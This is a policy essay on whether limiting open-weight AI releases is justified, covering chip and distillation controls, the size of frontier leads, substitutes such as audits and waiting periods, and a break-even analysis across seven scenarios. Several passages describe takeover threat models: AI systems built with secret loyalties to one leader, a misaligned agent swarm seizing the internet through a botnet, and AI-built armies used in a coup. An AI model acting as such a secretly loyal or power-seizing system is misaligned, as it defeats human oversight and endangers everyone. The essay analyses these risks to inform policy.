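Closed developers have been trying to stop others from distilling their models. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say better safeguards have helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5. They say the safeguards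 have also slowed Moonshot, which has turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's architecture.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The US government has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to give a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count together if they share work, so a company cannot avoid the rule by splitting one job between them. Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

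That threshold leaves enough chips to run a large model but not enough to train one quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, the version it released in January 2026. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 750 of them would need

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 19 million seconds,

or more than seven months. This leaves out the experiments a developer runs before the final training, on which companies such as Z.AI and MiniMax spend more computing power than on the training itself.

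In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that limits on distillation will have an effect sooner, because they hamper the post-training behind intermediate releases. Limits on computing power mainly affect the long pretraining runs behind new flagships.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027.

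Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot were the only open developer and released a flagship every six months, each three months behind the frontier at release, the lag would rise from three months to nine between releases and average six. With a year between releases, it would rise to 15 months and average nine.

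Other developers can fill some of the gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips, and he calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, though he thinks the change could eventually make Chinese companies less vulnerable to restrictions. American companies could also narrow the lag by publishing more, but a rich company's decision to publish does not guarantee a leading open model. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and it was 175 days behind the frontier.

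Chip controls and safeguards against distillation therefore act as a partial limit on open release, even though anyone may still publish. They give defenders more time before dangerous abilities become available for download. They also weaken the free alternative to closed models, which gives closed suppliers more power over customers. A government that uses these measures for security should count that added power as a drawback.

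### Time for safety or time to dominate

A developer with a lead can use some of it to work on safety. Suppose it is four months ahead and needs three months to find and fix a serious flaw. It can stop to do this and still be a month ahead. If it were only one month ahead, stopping would put it two months behind, and its managers would be under much more pressure to carry on.

The open-weight lag also gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a period when those with access to the best closed models can prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic used about four months this way when it gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview.

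A developer whose leaders want power can use its lead to hack rivals, design weapons or make itself indispensable to an army. To outsiders, it may at first look like a careful developer, since both keep their strongest models private and cite safety. But the careful developer has to give up part of its lead to make its models safer, while the one seeking power has a strong incentive to extend its lead.

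An open release by the leader would remove both the danger of concentrated power and the time its lead allows for safety work. A release by a developer further behind shortens the time defenders have, but leaves the leader just as far ahead of its closest rival with closed models, unless that rival learns something from the release.

### How large a lead would be enough

Forethought's coup scenarios and Kokotajlo's forecasts explain how a lead could become decisive, but they rely on reasoning about systems that did not exist when they appeared. A lead is long enough for domination if

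lead > time to build the means of control + time to use them

and nobody intervenes in the meantime. The answer depends heavily on what those means are. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated company network, so a single copy working without a break could make about 190 such attempts in four months. Building enough robots to replace an army would probably take years. A head of state who already commanded an automated army would need a much shorter lead than a company that had to build one.

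History offers some evidence that even a long lead in a powerful technology may not be enough to dominate other countries. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain control over the Soviet Union. It had only a few bombs at first, and it could not use bombs to govern a foreign country. Advanced AI might be different because it could help its owner produce weapons, plan their use and run the territory afterwards. The United States also never seriously attempted world domination, so the case does not show what a more ruthless government could have done.

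An average score is a poor guide to whether a lead is decisive. Within a few months, OpenAI's models went from never passing AISI's hardest test to passing it in every completed run. A company could be modestly ahead on a general index and still be the only one with the particular ability it needs. A rule that set the danger level at a lead of, say, 20 points would miss such a case.

### Why a release may not narrow the lead

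A closed leader can adopt what others publish and keep its own discoveries secret. Suppose the leader has 10 units of computing power and an open developer has 1. The open developer publishes a method that doubles what each unit can do, and the leader adopts it. The leader now has the equivalent of 20 units and the open developer has 2, so the leader's advantage is still tenfold. If the leader also discovers an equally good method and keeps it secret, it has the equivalent of 40 units against 2, and its advantage grows to twentyfold.

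Some methods give better-equipped developers a larger benefit even when everyone has them. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves proportionally more computing power in larger training runs.

Moonshot, an open developer, might have helped richer rivals with its work on Kimi K3. Moonshot says that two new architectural designs, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. It has described the designs publicly, so a company with ten times Moonshot's computing power can try them too. Outsiders cannot tell whether any closed developer has done so, or whether the leaders already had something as good.

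Knowledge also leaks from closed developers to open ones, as it did with reasoning models. Researchers change jobs and take ideas with them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But even if an open developer understood a new method on the day it appeared, a three-month training run would give the leader three more months to advance.

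Distillation is probably the most valuable way for open developers to benefit from closed developers' work. If closed developers manage to block it, or keep their best models entirely internal, open developers will learn much less from them, while closed developers can still study every open release. Restricting distillation could therefore make open release less effective at narrowing the lead.

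Who publishes matters more than how many models are published. If the leader published its best model, everyone with enough chips could start from the leader's level. If a developer six months behind publishes, its users and weaker competitors benefit, while the leader loses some customers at most and may learn something useful. That developer can give away less by publishing the weights without its training data and methods, but it has to reveal the architecture because people need it to run the model.

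### Small, moderate and overwhelming leads

Public scores in May 2026 suggested that OpenAI led Google and Anthropic by only two or three months. When several independent developers are this close, publishing the most dangerous models would add little restraint on the leader, and it would take away the short time developers have to test and defenders have to prepare.

Open release is most useful as a check on power when the leader is perhaps six months to a year ahead of every rival. A follower's model is still good enough to replace the leader's for many purposes, and other companies can build on it to compete. A careful leader also keeps most of the time its lead provides for safety work, since the followers' releases do not let rivals catch up. This argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the harm from releasing it does not shrink when somebody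 else has a better one.

If the lead is overwhelming, the followers' models can no longer restrain the leader. People can still use them to do private work or to avoid a supplier's censorship, and criminals can still misuse them. Limiting their release would prevent some harm without making the leader much more powerful, but it would leave everyone else with even less independence. If the leader released its own model, that could restore the balance of power, but it would also make the most dangerous model available to everyone.

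Outsiders may not be able to tell when a moderate lead has become overwhelming, because the leader may never sell the models that give it that lead. A government that wants rivals to be able to restrain the leader therefore has to act while the lead still looks moderate, and it needs to know which models the leader is using internally.

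## Other ways to limit concentrated power

Publishing a model is one way to keep a leader from gaining too much power, but it is dangerous if the model could help people make weapons. If other measures would prevent this concentration of power at less risk, the fear of it is a poor reason to publish such a model. Several other measures might work, but most depend on the continued cooperation of the people they are meant to restrain.

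### Sharing dangerous abilities with a few independent parties

Forethought argues that nobody should be the only one with a dangerous AI ability, but it does not conclude that everyone should have it. Who gets access would depend on the ability. Forethought would give planning and strategy abilities to as many people as possible, ideally the public, and hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems. A company's employees and auditors would get access to models that can do AI research, so that no executive could use them alone to build a secret loyalty into an AI system. Military abilities would stay within government, overseen by several bodies.

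This removes exclusive access without giving dangerous capabilities to thousands of strangers. Forethought warns that if no one is allowed to use a dangerous model, the safeguards have to be impossible to get around. Otherwise, the first person to get around them would be the only one with the model's capabilities.

Forethought's proposed audits are meant to guard against hidden control of a model. Auditors would examine the model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code with its full change history. The company would store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that people could later check whether anyone had altered them. A test team would also try to plant a secret loyalty to see whether the company's defences would stop it. If each of three independent auditors had a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one did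 would be 87.5%, but that chance could be close to zero if all three relied on the same compromised AI.

Buying military AI from several suppliers limits how much of an army one company could secretly control. With three equal suppliers, a secret loyalty in one company's robots would affect a third of the army's robots. That might still be enough for a coup unless the other two-thirds could intervene, since a few battalions have sometimes sufficed. Using several suppliers also gives no protection against a head of state whom all the robots openly obey. To prevent that, Forethought wants orders to pass through several officials, so that no single person commands enough robots to seize power.

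### Access for researchers and evaluators

Structured access can give safety researchers much of what open weights offer. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have roughly the same access as an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that American law require this of every frontier company, and adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry.

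The arrangement has already allowed METR to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. No open release could have made this estimate possible, because it drew on private data and unreleased models. But Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Evaluators make it harder for a company to hide what it is doing. But they do not give a newspaper or a foreign ministry a model to use, and they cannot stop the company unless someone with authority acts on their reports.

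### Release after a delay

A developer could keep each model closed while it is among the most capable and publish the weights later. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes making this a condition of an antitrust exemption, which American AI companies want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. To get the exemption, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A company that stopped publishing would presumably lose its exemption, so it would have a stronger reason to keep this promise than a voluntary one.

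The delay must be short for the releases to matter. If the best open models are six months behind the frontier, a company that waits a year will publish something worse than what people can already download. The Manhattan Institute accepts that only a narrow range of models is both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. That range would have to exclude any model, however old, that could help create a pandemic virus, because such a short delay doesn't leave enough time to prepare for a pandemic.

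### Public computing and a research commons

Public computing would reduce dependence on the companies that own the chips. At Hyperstack's price for the 32 chips it used to run Kimi K3, a government could rent the same setup for each of 100 universities for about $56 million a year in total. Training is far more expensive, and a research commons of the kind Konwinski wants would need billions of dollars to build its own frontier model.

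A public computing commons would need somebody else's weights until it had a strong model of its own. Public computing is therefore mostly a complement to open release. It lets people run published models they otherwise couldn't, but if developers stop publishing, researchers will have machines and no strong model to run on them. A government that owns the machines can also decide who uses them, so a commons limits the power of companies more effectively than the power of the state that funds it.

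### Testing and transparency laws

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that earn over $500 million a year and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Neither law requires state approval before a developer releases a model.

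Because of the exemptions, these laws should not drive small developers out of the market. The laws give outsiders some information about the largest companies, though it may be poor, and take no power away from those companies. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 in addition to its existing safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document to comply with the law and use another to make its real decisions.

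The computing threshold also misses the leading open models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the Chinese models trained with the most computing power used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold in SB 53. On that estimate, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would fall below the threshold even if their developers were based in California. A threshold based on tested abilities would cover such models, but someone would have to test every plausible candidate.

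Amodei's proposed federal law would go much further, though it too would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that government agencies or licensed testers would test each model for risks involving biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training, release or use inside the company. States could pass stricter laws.

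A regulator's power to block internal use is important because a company trying to dominate others would have no reason to release its best model, and open release by a follower can't restrict that model. But a president who controlled the regulator could use the same power to hold back a critic's company and approve an ally's. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring risk is so weak.

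### Slowing the frontier

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

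The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can start the training run in January with better methods than they had in November.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the research itself. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

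| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Later milestones are delayed by more than the wait itself, probably because each generation of models arrives late and so starts work late on the next. The delay is still only a few months, because the company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not gain that much time. These figures all come from one forecasting model and are very uncertain, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for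 predicting dates.

A waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve other models would help limit concentrated power by weakening the feedback loop that might let one company outrun the rest. But the model's owner could still use it during that time to hack a rival or plan a political campaign. If the public has to wait too, insiders have the model to themselves for longer. Anthropic has recently paused general release of its new frontier models, which extends exclusive access however good its safety reasons are.

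Voluntary delays are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Evaluators with real access could check both. A legal duty to delay would also prevent the company from ending the delay as soon as a competitor caught up.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* expects American restrictions on computing power or automated research to shrink America's lead over China but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies develop at full speed and only delay release, the gap between their best models and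 China's might even widen. That would preserve America's advantage by keeping the best models inside a few American companies.

Lifland thinks a few months will not be enough. He wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligence safe could take many years and the American lead is much shorter. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

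### Limits when the leading open models are Chinese

A government can limit release only if it has authority over the developer. Chinese companies supply nearly all up-to-date open language models, according to *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (Transpacifica, July 2026). *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) raises the question of whether another country could enforce a ban on open-weight models. For the United States, the answer is mostly no.

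Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered closed weights but exempted published ones. The Commerce Department began to rescind the rule four months later, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

The American government could forbid American companies to use or host Chinese models, or blacklist their developers. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) wrote that the government seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies. Such measures would do little to stop attackers, but they would push American customers back to a few closed suppliers. They might therefore concentrate power without making anyone much safer.

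Export controls work better when someone still holds what they restrict. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can reduce the risks only at the right chokepoints. The June 2026 order stopped Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic still had the weights. It also gave foreign developers a selling point. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen two days after the order, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Lawfare treats these launches as responses to the order, though work on the models must have begun earlier.

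If only American developers have to limit their releases, the limit delays public access to an ability until a Chinese open model catches up, which would take roughly six or seven months at the current gap. Like any short delay, this helps more against hacking than against biological weapons. Just Security argues that shutting down American open development would probably not slow China, and would leave people who want a downloadable model even more dependent on Chinese ones.

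The Chinese government can enforce limits on these developers. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft export controls that would require a licence to export the weights of some advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need a licence if it met any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training calculations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had crossed the parameter threshold. A company could stay under that threshold by designing a slightly smaller model, but the model would still need a licence if it ranked in the top ten.

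The draft is much milder than a ban. It does not cover weights that are already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs. The consultation ran until 15 November. Companies have had to register covered exports since the draft appeared, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

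China's government has reasons to limit some releases and to allow most of them. Its commerce ministry cites the risk that attackers will use advanced models against critical infrastructure. But Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to optimise for. They expect a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, officials review frontier models, and the most sensitive ones stay in China.

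If Beijing adopts such a system, the United States and China could in principle agree on which models nobody should publish. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials will misjudge some models, and a single mistake would spread worldwide. The agreement would also disadvantage the rest of the world, because the two governments would decide which AI others could hold independently while each kept its own strongest models.

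### Who can take each protection away

Most of these measures work only while powerful people allow them to continue, but a published model stays available because no one can delete every copy.

| Protection | What it mainly checks | Who could end it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing abilities with selected parties | Exclusive access | The developer, or a government that gives it orders | Whatever the recipients had already fixed or learned |
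| Audits and embedded evaluators | Hidden control and secrecy | The developer, unless a law requires them | Findings about older models |
| Several military suppliers | One company's control over an army | The head of state or defence ministry | Machines already in service |
| Public computing | Dependence on private hardware | The government that pays for it | Little, if the government owns the machines |
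| Testing and transparency laws | Secret or reckless development | The legislature, or an executive that stops enforcing them | Published reports |
| Waiting periods | A runaway lead | The company if voluntary, the state if compulsory | The time already gained |
| Delayed open release | Dependence on closed suppliers | The developer, before each release | Every model already published |
| Immediate open release | Dependence on closed suppliers and exclusive access | Nobody, for models already published | Every copy |

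People seeking power are most likely to remove a safeguard just when others need it. An audit programme that has run for ten years gives little protection if the chief executive cancels it the month before a coup. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but replies that removing some of them would require more than one person's consent, and that safeguards might prevent leaders from ever having a tempting opportunity to seize power.

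A protection that someone can revoke may still be better than one that nobody can. Suppose audits would stop 60% of attempts to seize power, but a plotter has a 40% chance of cancelling them first. The audits would then stop 36% of attempts, which is better than a published model that can't be withdrawn but stops only 20%. If the plotter's chance of cancelling the audits rose to 80%, they would stop only 12% of attempts, and the published model would be better.

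Audits are harder to cancel when more people have to agree to it. If one official can end the audits, and a plotter has a 30% chance of winning that official over, the audits have a 30% chance of failing. If three independent bodies must all agree, each with the same 30% chance of being won over, the chance of failure falls to 2.7%. Laws are also harder to repeal than company policies are to change. Forethought recommends contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over especially dangerous projects. These safeguards help little if one party controls all the bodies involved, and they are easiest to set up before anyone has a decisive lead.

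An open release can't be undone, so its mistakes are permanent too, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad testing law. A permanent release also doesn't guarantee a supply of new models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. If Beijing cut them off, everyone could keep Kimi K3.1 Pro but might never be able to download its successor.

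## The trade-off worked through in seven scenarios

A limit is justified when the safety costs of a release exceed its other benefits plus the concentration risk it removes beyond what substitutes would remove. Substitutes are measures such as audits, waiting periods and sharing a model with selected parties. In symbols, a limit is justified when

*S* > *B* + *V* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁)

where every term except *V* covers one year, and *S*, *B* and *V* count lives lost or their equivalent.

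| Term | Meaning | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Safety costs: the harm the release adds through misuse and loss of control | Experts have estimated misuse; nobody has measured loss of control |
| *B* | Other benefits, such as research, competition and privacy | Partly; nobody has measured how much outside safety research reduces later dangers |
| *V* | The harm of an extreme seizure of power | Nobody; it is mostly a moral judgement |
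| *p*₀ | The yearly chance of a seizure with the substitutes but without the release | Nobody |
| *p*₁ | The yearly chance with the substitutes and the release | Nobody |

The difference *p*₀ − *p*₁ can be negative, because a release may help an actor who is already dominant. It is also hard to estimate. The US agency NTIA wrote in 2024 that the effect of open weights on competition between AI companies was uncertain, and the chance of a coup is much harder to observe than market shares. Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high" but gives no number in its main text.

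*分散还是集中？* (高, 2026) reports that David Sacks summed up his disagreement with Amodei as whether frontier AI is too powerful to disperse or too powerful to concentrate. Both claims could be true, since *S* and *V* can both be very large. They need to settle how far a release would reduce the chance of a seizure of power.

### A break-even calculation

Greenblatt estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause 100,000 deaths a year. Suppose that an extreme seizure of power is as bad as a billion deaths, and leave out the other benefits for now. Release then breaks even when it cuts the yearly chance of a seizure by

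100,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points.

A fall from 0.05% to 0.04% a year would be enough. Someone who counts a seizure of power as equal to a billion deaths considers it about as bad as a one-in-eight chance that everyone alive dies. Some people would put the figure higher, because Forethought thinks coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, which would also harm future generations. Others would put it much lower, because people have lived through dictatorships and later overthrown them.

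Changing one input at a time moves the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the inputs | Cut in the yearly chance of a seizure needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 points |
| Misuse kills 12,000 people a year (Righetti's central estimate) | 0.0012 points |
| Misuse kills 305,000 a year (the top of Righetti's range) | 0.03 points |
| A seizure is as bad as 10 million deaths | 1 point |
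| A seizure is as bad as the death of all 8 billion people | 0.00125 points |
| Other benefits are worth $250 billion a year, at $5 million a life | 0.005 points |
| Release also raises the yearly chance of human extinction by 0.001 points | 0.018 points |

If a release would cut the chance of a seizure of power by 0.005 percentage points, it is harmful on the original inputs and clearly beneficial on Righetti's central estimate. Nobody could tell from experience whether the cut was 0.005 points or 0.02, because at 0.05% a year, a seizure would happen about once in 2,000 years. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but their leaders needed human supporters, so these cases are little help in estimating the chance of a coup that doesn't need them.

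A supporter of open release can therefore always name a probability that is too small to check but large enough to win the argument. Supporters of limits can do the same with the probability of extinction. In the last row of the table, raising that probability by one in 100,000 a year adds 80,000 expected deaths, almost as many as Greenblatt's total estimate for biological weapons.

It is also unclear whether release lowers the chance of a seizure at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that release lowers it by 0.02 points and a 40% chance that release raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then only 0.004 points, less than half of what release needs to break even.

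The evidence on misuse is better, since it includes expert surveys and a laboratory trial, but still poor. The rule is most useful for cases where one side of the inequality is many times larger than the other, and for finding which fact would change the answer. It can't settle cases where the two sides are within a factor of two or three of each other.

### How the seven cases work

Each case concerns a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In the cases where progress is fast, the model can also speed up AI research. Publishing a model without dangerous abilities adds almost no risk, so limiting its release would not be justified in any of the seven cases.

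*V* stays at a billion lives, *S* is 100,000 unless stated otherwise, and *B* is zero. The chances of a seizure are invented. Nobody has published recommendations for all seven cases, so those below are inferred from what each side has written. The July letter on open weights represents the view that open release is a check on power. Amodei represents support for limits, and Greenblatt represents support for release up to a threshold.

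### Slow progress, many developers and small leads

Suppose ten independent companies are within three months of one another and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. A customer who loses one supplier has nine others, and anyone planning a coup would face nine rivals with similar AI. If the yearly chance of a seizure of power is 0.01%, an open release that cut it by a fifth would lower it by 0.002 percentage points, saving an expected 20,000 lives. That is a fifth of the expected loss of life from the release's safety risks, so a limit is justified.

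Scott Alexander, who opposed openness in 2015, now thinks governments can wait to ban dangerous open models. In August 2026, he argued in Astral Codex Ten that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects a small attack to frighten governments into a ban before a large one happens. If someone attempts an AI-assisted attack every two years on average, and AI takes four years to go from the twofold increase to the thousandfold one, the chance of at least one warning in that time is about 86%.

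His argument is a good reason not to ban models that are only slightly dangerous. But a ban imposed after the first attack does nothing about copies people already have, and attackers can later use those copies with better methods and tools.

The July signatories would publish the model, since they want policymakers to keep "the frontier plural". Amodei would test it and block its release if it failed. Greenblatt would probably accept the release, but less readily than usual, because slow progress gives governments more time to deal with later dangers without help from open models.

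The limit would no longer be justified if an equally dangerous model were already public, since releasing another would add little harm. With ten developers this could easily happen, so a limit is worth little here unless it applies to all ten.

### Slow progress with a few companies far ahead

Suppose two companies are more than a year ahead of everyone else, and a challenger that has nearly caught up wants to publish its model. If the yearly chance of a seizure of power is 0.1% and the release cuts it by a fifth, the chance falls by 0.02 percentage points. That reduction is equivalent to saving 200,000 lives, twice the release's expected harm to safety.

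Slow progress makes the benefit last. After a year, the published model would be only 14 points further behind. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. People may also come to depend less on hosting companies, because models that fit on consumer hardware have matched the frontier's performance within a year, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings.

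Open models can already take business from two dominant companies. Cloutier and colleagues report that the hosting company Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They describe a fear that AI models will become interchangeable, which would destroy the leading companies' profit margins. This is good evidence that open models weaken a supplier's hold over its customers, but much weaker evidence that they would prevent a coup, which does not depend on customers.

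The July signatories' argument is strongest in this scenario, and Greenblatt would also accept the release. Amodei would test the model, though he wants less rigorous tests for models behind the frontier than for those at it. Less rigorous tests would help a challenger only if its model could still pass them.

But slow progress also gives courts and legislatures time to act. If competition law removed three-quarters of the risk that the release would have removed, the release itself would reduce the risk by only 0.005 points. That is worth 50,000 lives, so a limit would be justified. Overall, the case narrowly favors publishing the model, but it favors a limit if the government can restrain the two companies by other means. The inputs are poor, and this is the closest call of the seven scenarios.

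### Fast progress with several close rivals

Suppose the frontier rises by 70 points a year and three independent companies are within weeks of one another. A published model would be a useful check for only a few weeks, but the three companies could still check each other.

The safety risk is much higher than in the slow cases. Alexander says he feared openness more in 2016 because he imagined that anyone with the leading algorithms could run their own frontier laboratory. Today, people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, which he finds less frightening. That reassurance no longer holds once the downloaded model can do AI research and its user has enough chips.

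Fast progress also leaves less time for a small attack to serve as a warning. If AI takes six months to go from doubling the effectiveness of biological attacks to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of a small attack in that time falls from 86% to about 22%. Alexander acknowledges this weakness in his argument, although he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly.

The danger comes from misaligned AI agents as well as from attackers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a life is valued at $5 million, $300 billion of damage is equivalent to 60,000 deaths.

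Suppose that publishing a model that can do AI research raises the yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. This adds 8 million expected deaths, so the release would have to cut the chance of a seizure of power by 0.81 percentage points to offset them. If the three rivals already keep that chance down to 0.5%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

Greenblatt changes sides in this case because the model is above his threshold. Amodei would want tests and a waiting period before companies could use the model for research. The July signatories would probably still publish it so that outsiders could keep up. But a release would add competitors, and companies under pressure from rivals already find it hard to slow down. The employees' letter reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, signed by 1,224 people at frontier companies,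 describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

This is the clearest case for a limit. It would be weaker if the three companies all answered to one government, because they could no longer check that government. It would also be weaker if, as Tse and colleagues think, open release does not make loss of control more likely. Whether a limit is justified would then depend again on misuse, and on how much good a model can do before it goes out of date.

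### Fast progress with one company far ahead

Forethought describes how such a company might take over a country. Its AI automates its own development, replaces all the employees and makes years of technological progress in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones to disable military and government officials.

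Suppose the chance of something like this is 5% a year. The concentration risk is then 50 million expected deaths a year, far more than in any of the cases so far. But releasing a follower's model would barely reduce that risk. If the release cut the chance by a thousandth, or 0.005 percentage points, it would save 50,000 expected lives and lose 100,000. A limit on the follower is therefore justified, even though the danger of concentrated power is enormous.

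Publishing the leader's own model would do far more to reduce concentrated power, but it would also have far greater drawbacks. The table compares publishing the model with sharing it among four independent organisations.

| What happens to the leader's model | Yearly chance of a seizure | Added yearly chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps it | 5% | none | none | none |
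| Four independent organisations share it | 3% | 0.05 points | 20 million | 4 million |
| Anyone can download it | 2.5% | 1 point | 25 million | 80 million |

Once four organisations have the model, open release would save only another 5 million lives and cause another 76 million deaths. On these numbers, sharing is clearly better than both secrecy and open release.

Amodei would slow the leader. He writes that his preferred version of pacing would hold back the best models without constraining companies that are catching up, including those with open weights. This would help whether or not anyone published anything, though Anthropic might be the leader and would then have to accept the restriction. Greenblatt would oppose publishing the leader's model but would want outside safety researchers to have access to it. The July signatories would want challengers to publish, which would do little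 in this scenario.

The conclusion about the leader's model would change if the company refused to share it with anyone and nobody could force it to. The choice would then be between secrecy and an open release, perhaps by an employee. Release would be better if it added less than about 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of extinction, but nobody knows whether the increase would be that small.

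### A single government project

In another of Forethought's scenarios, the US government merges frontier AI development into one project in 2030. The head of the project gradually replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it make all later systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has AI capable enough to detect this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a war, combat robots surround the White House.

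The project would not publish its best model, so the question is whether companies should publish theirs before the merger. Those models would give auditors, courts and opposition parties some AI that the project had not built. Forethought thinks centralisation could give the project a lead of many years, so the published models would become less useful over time.

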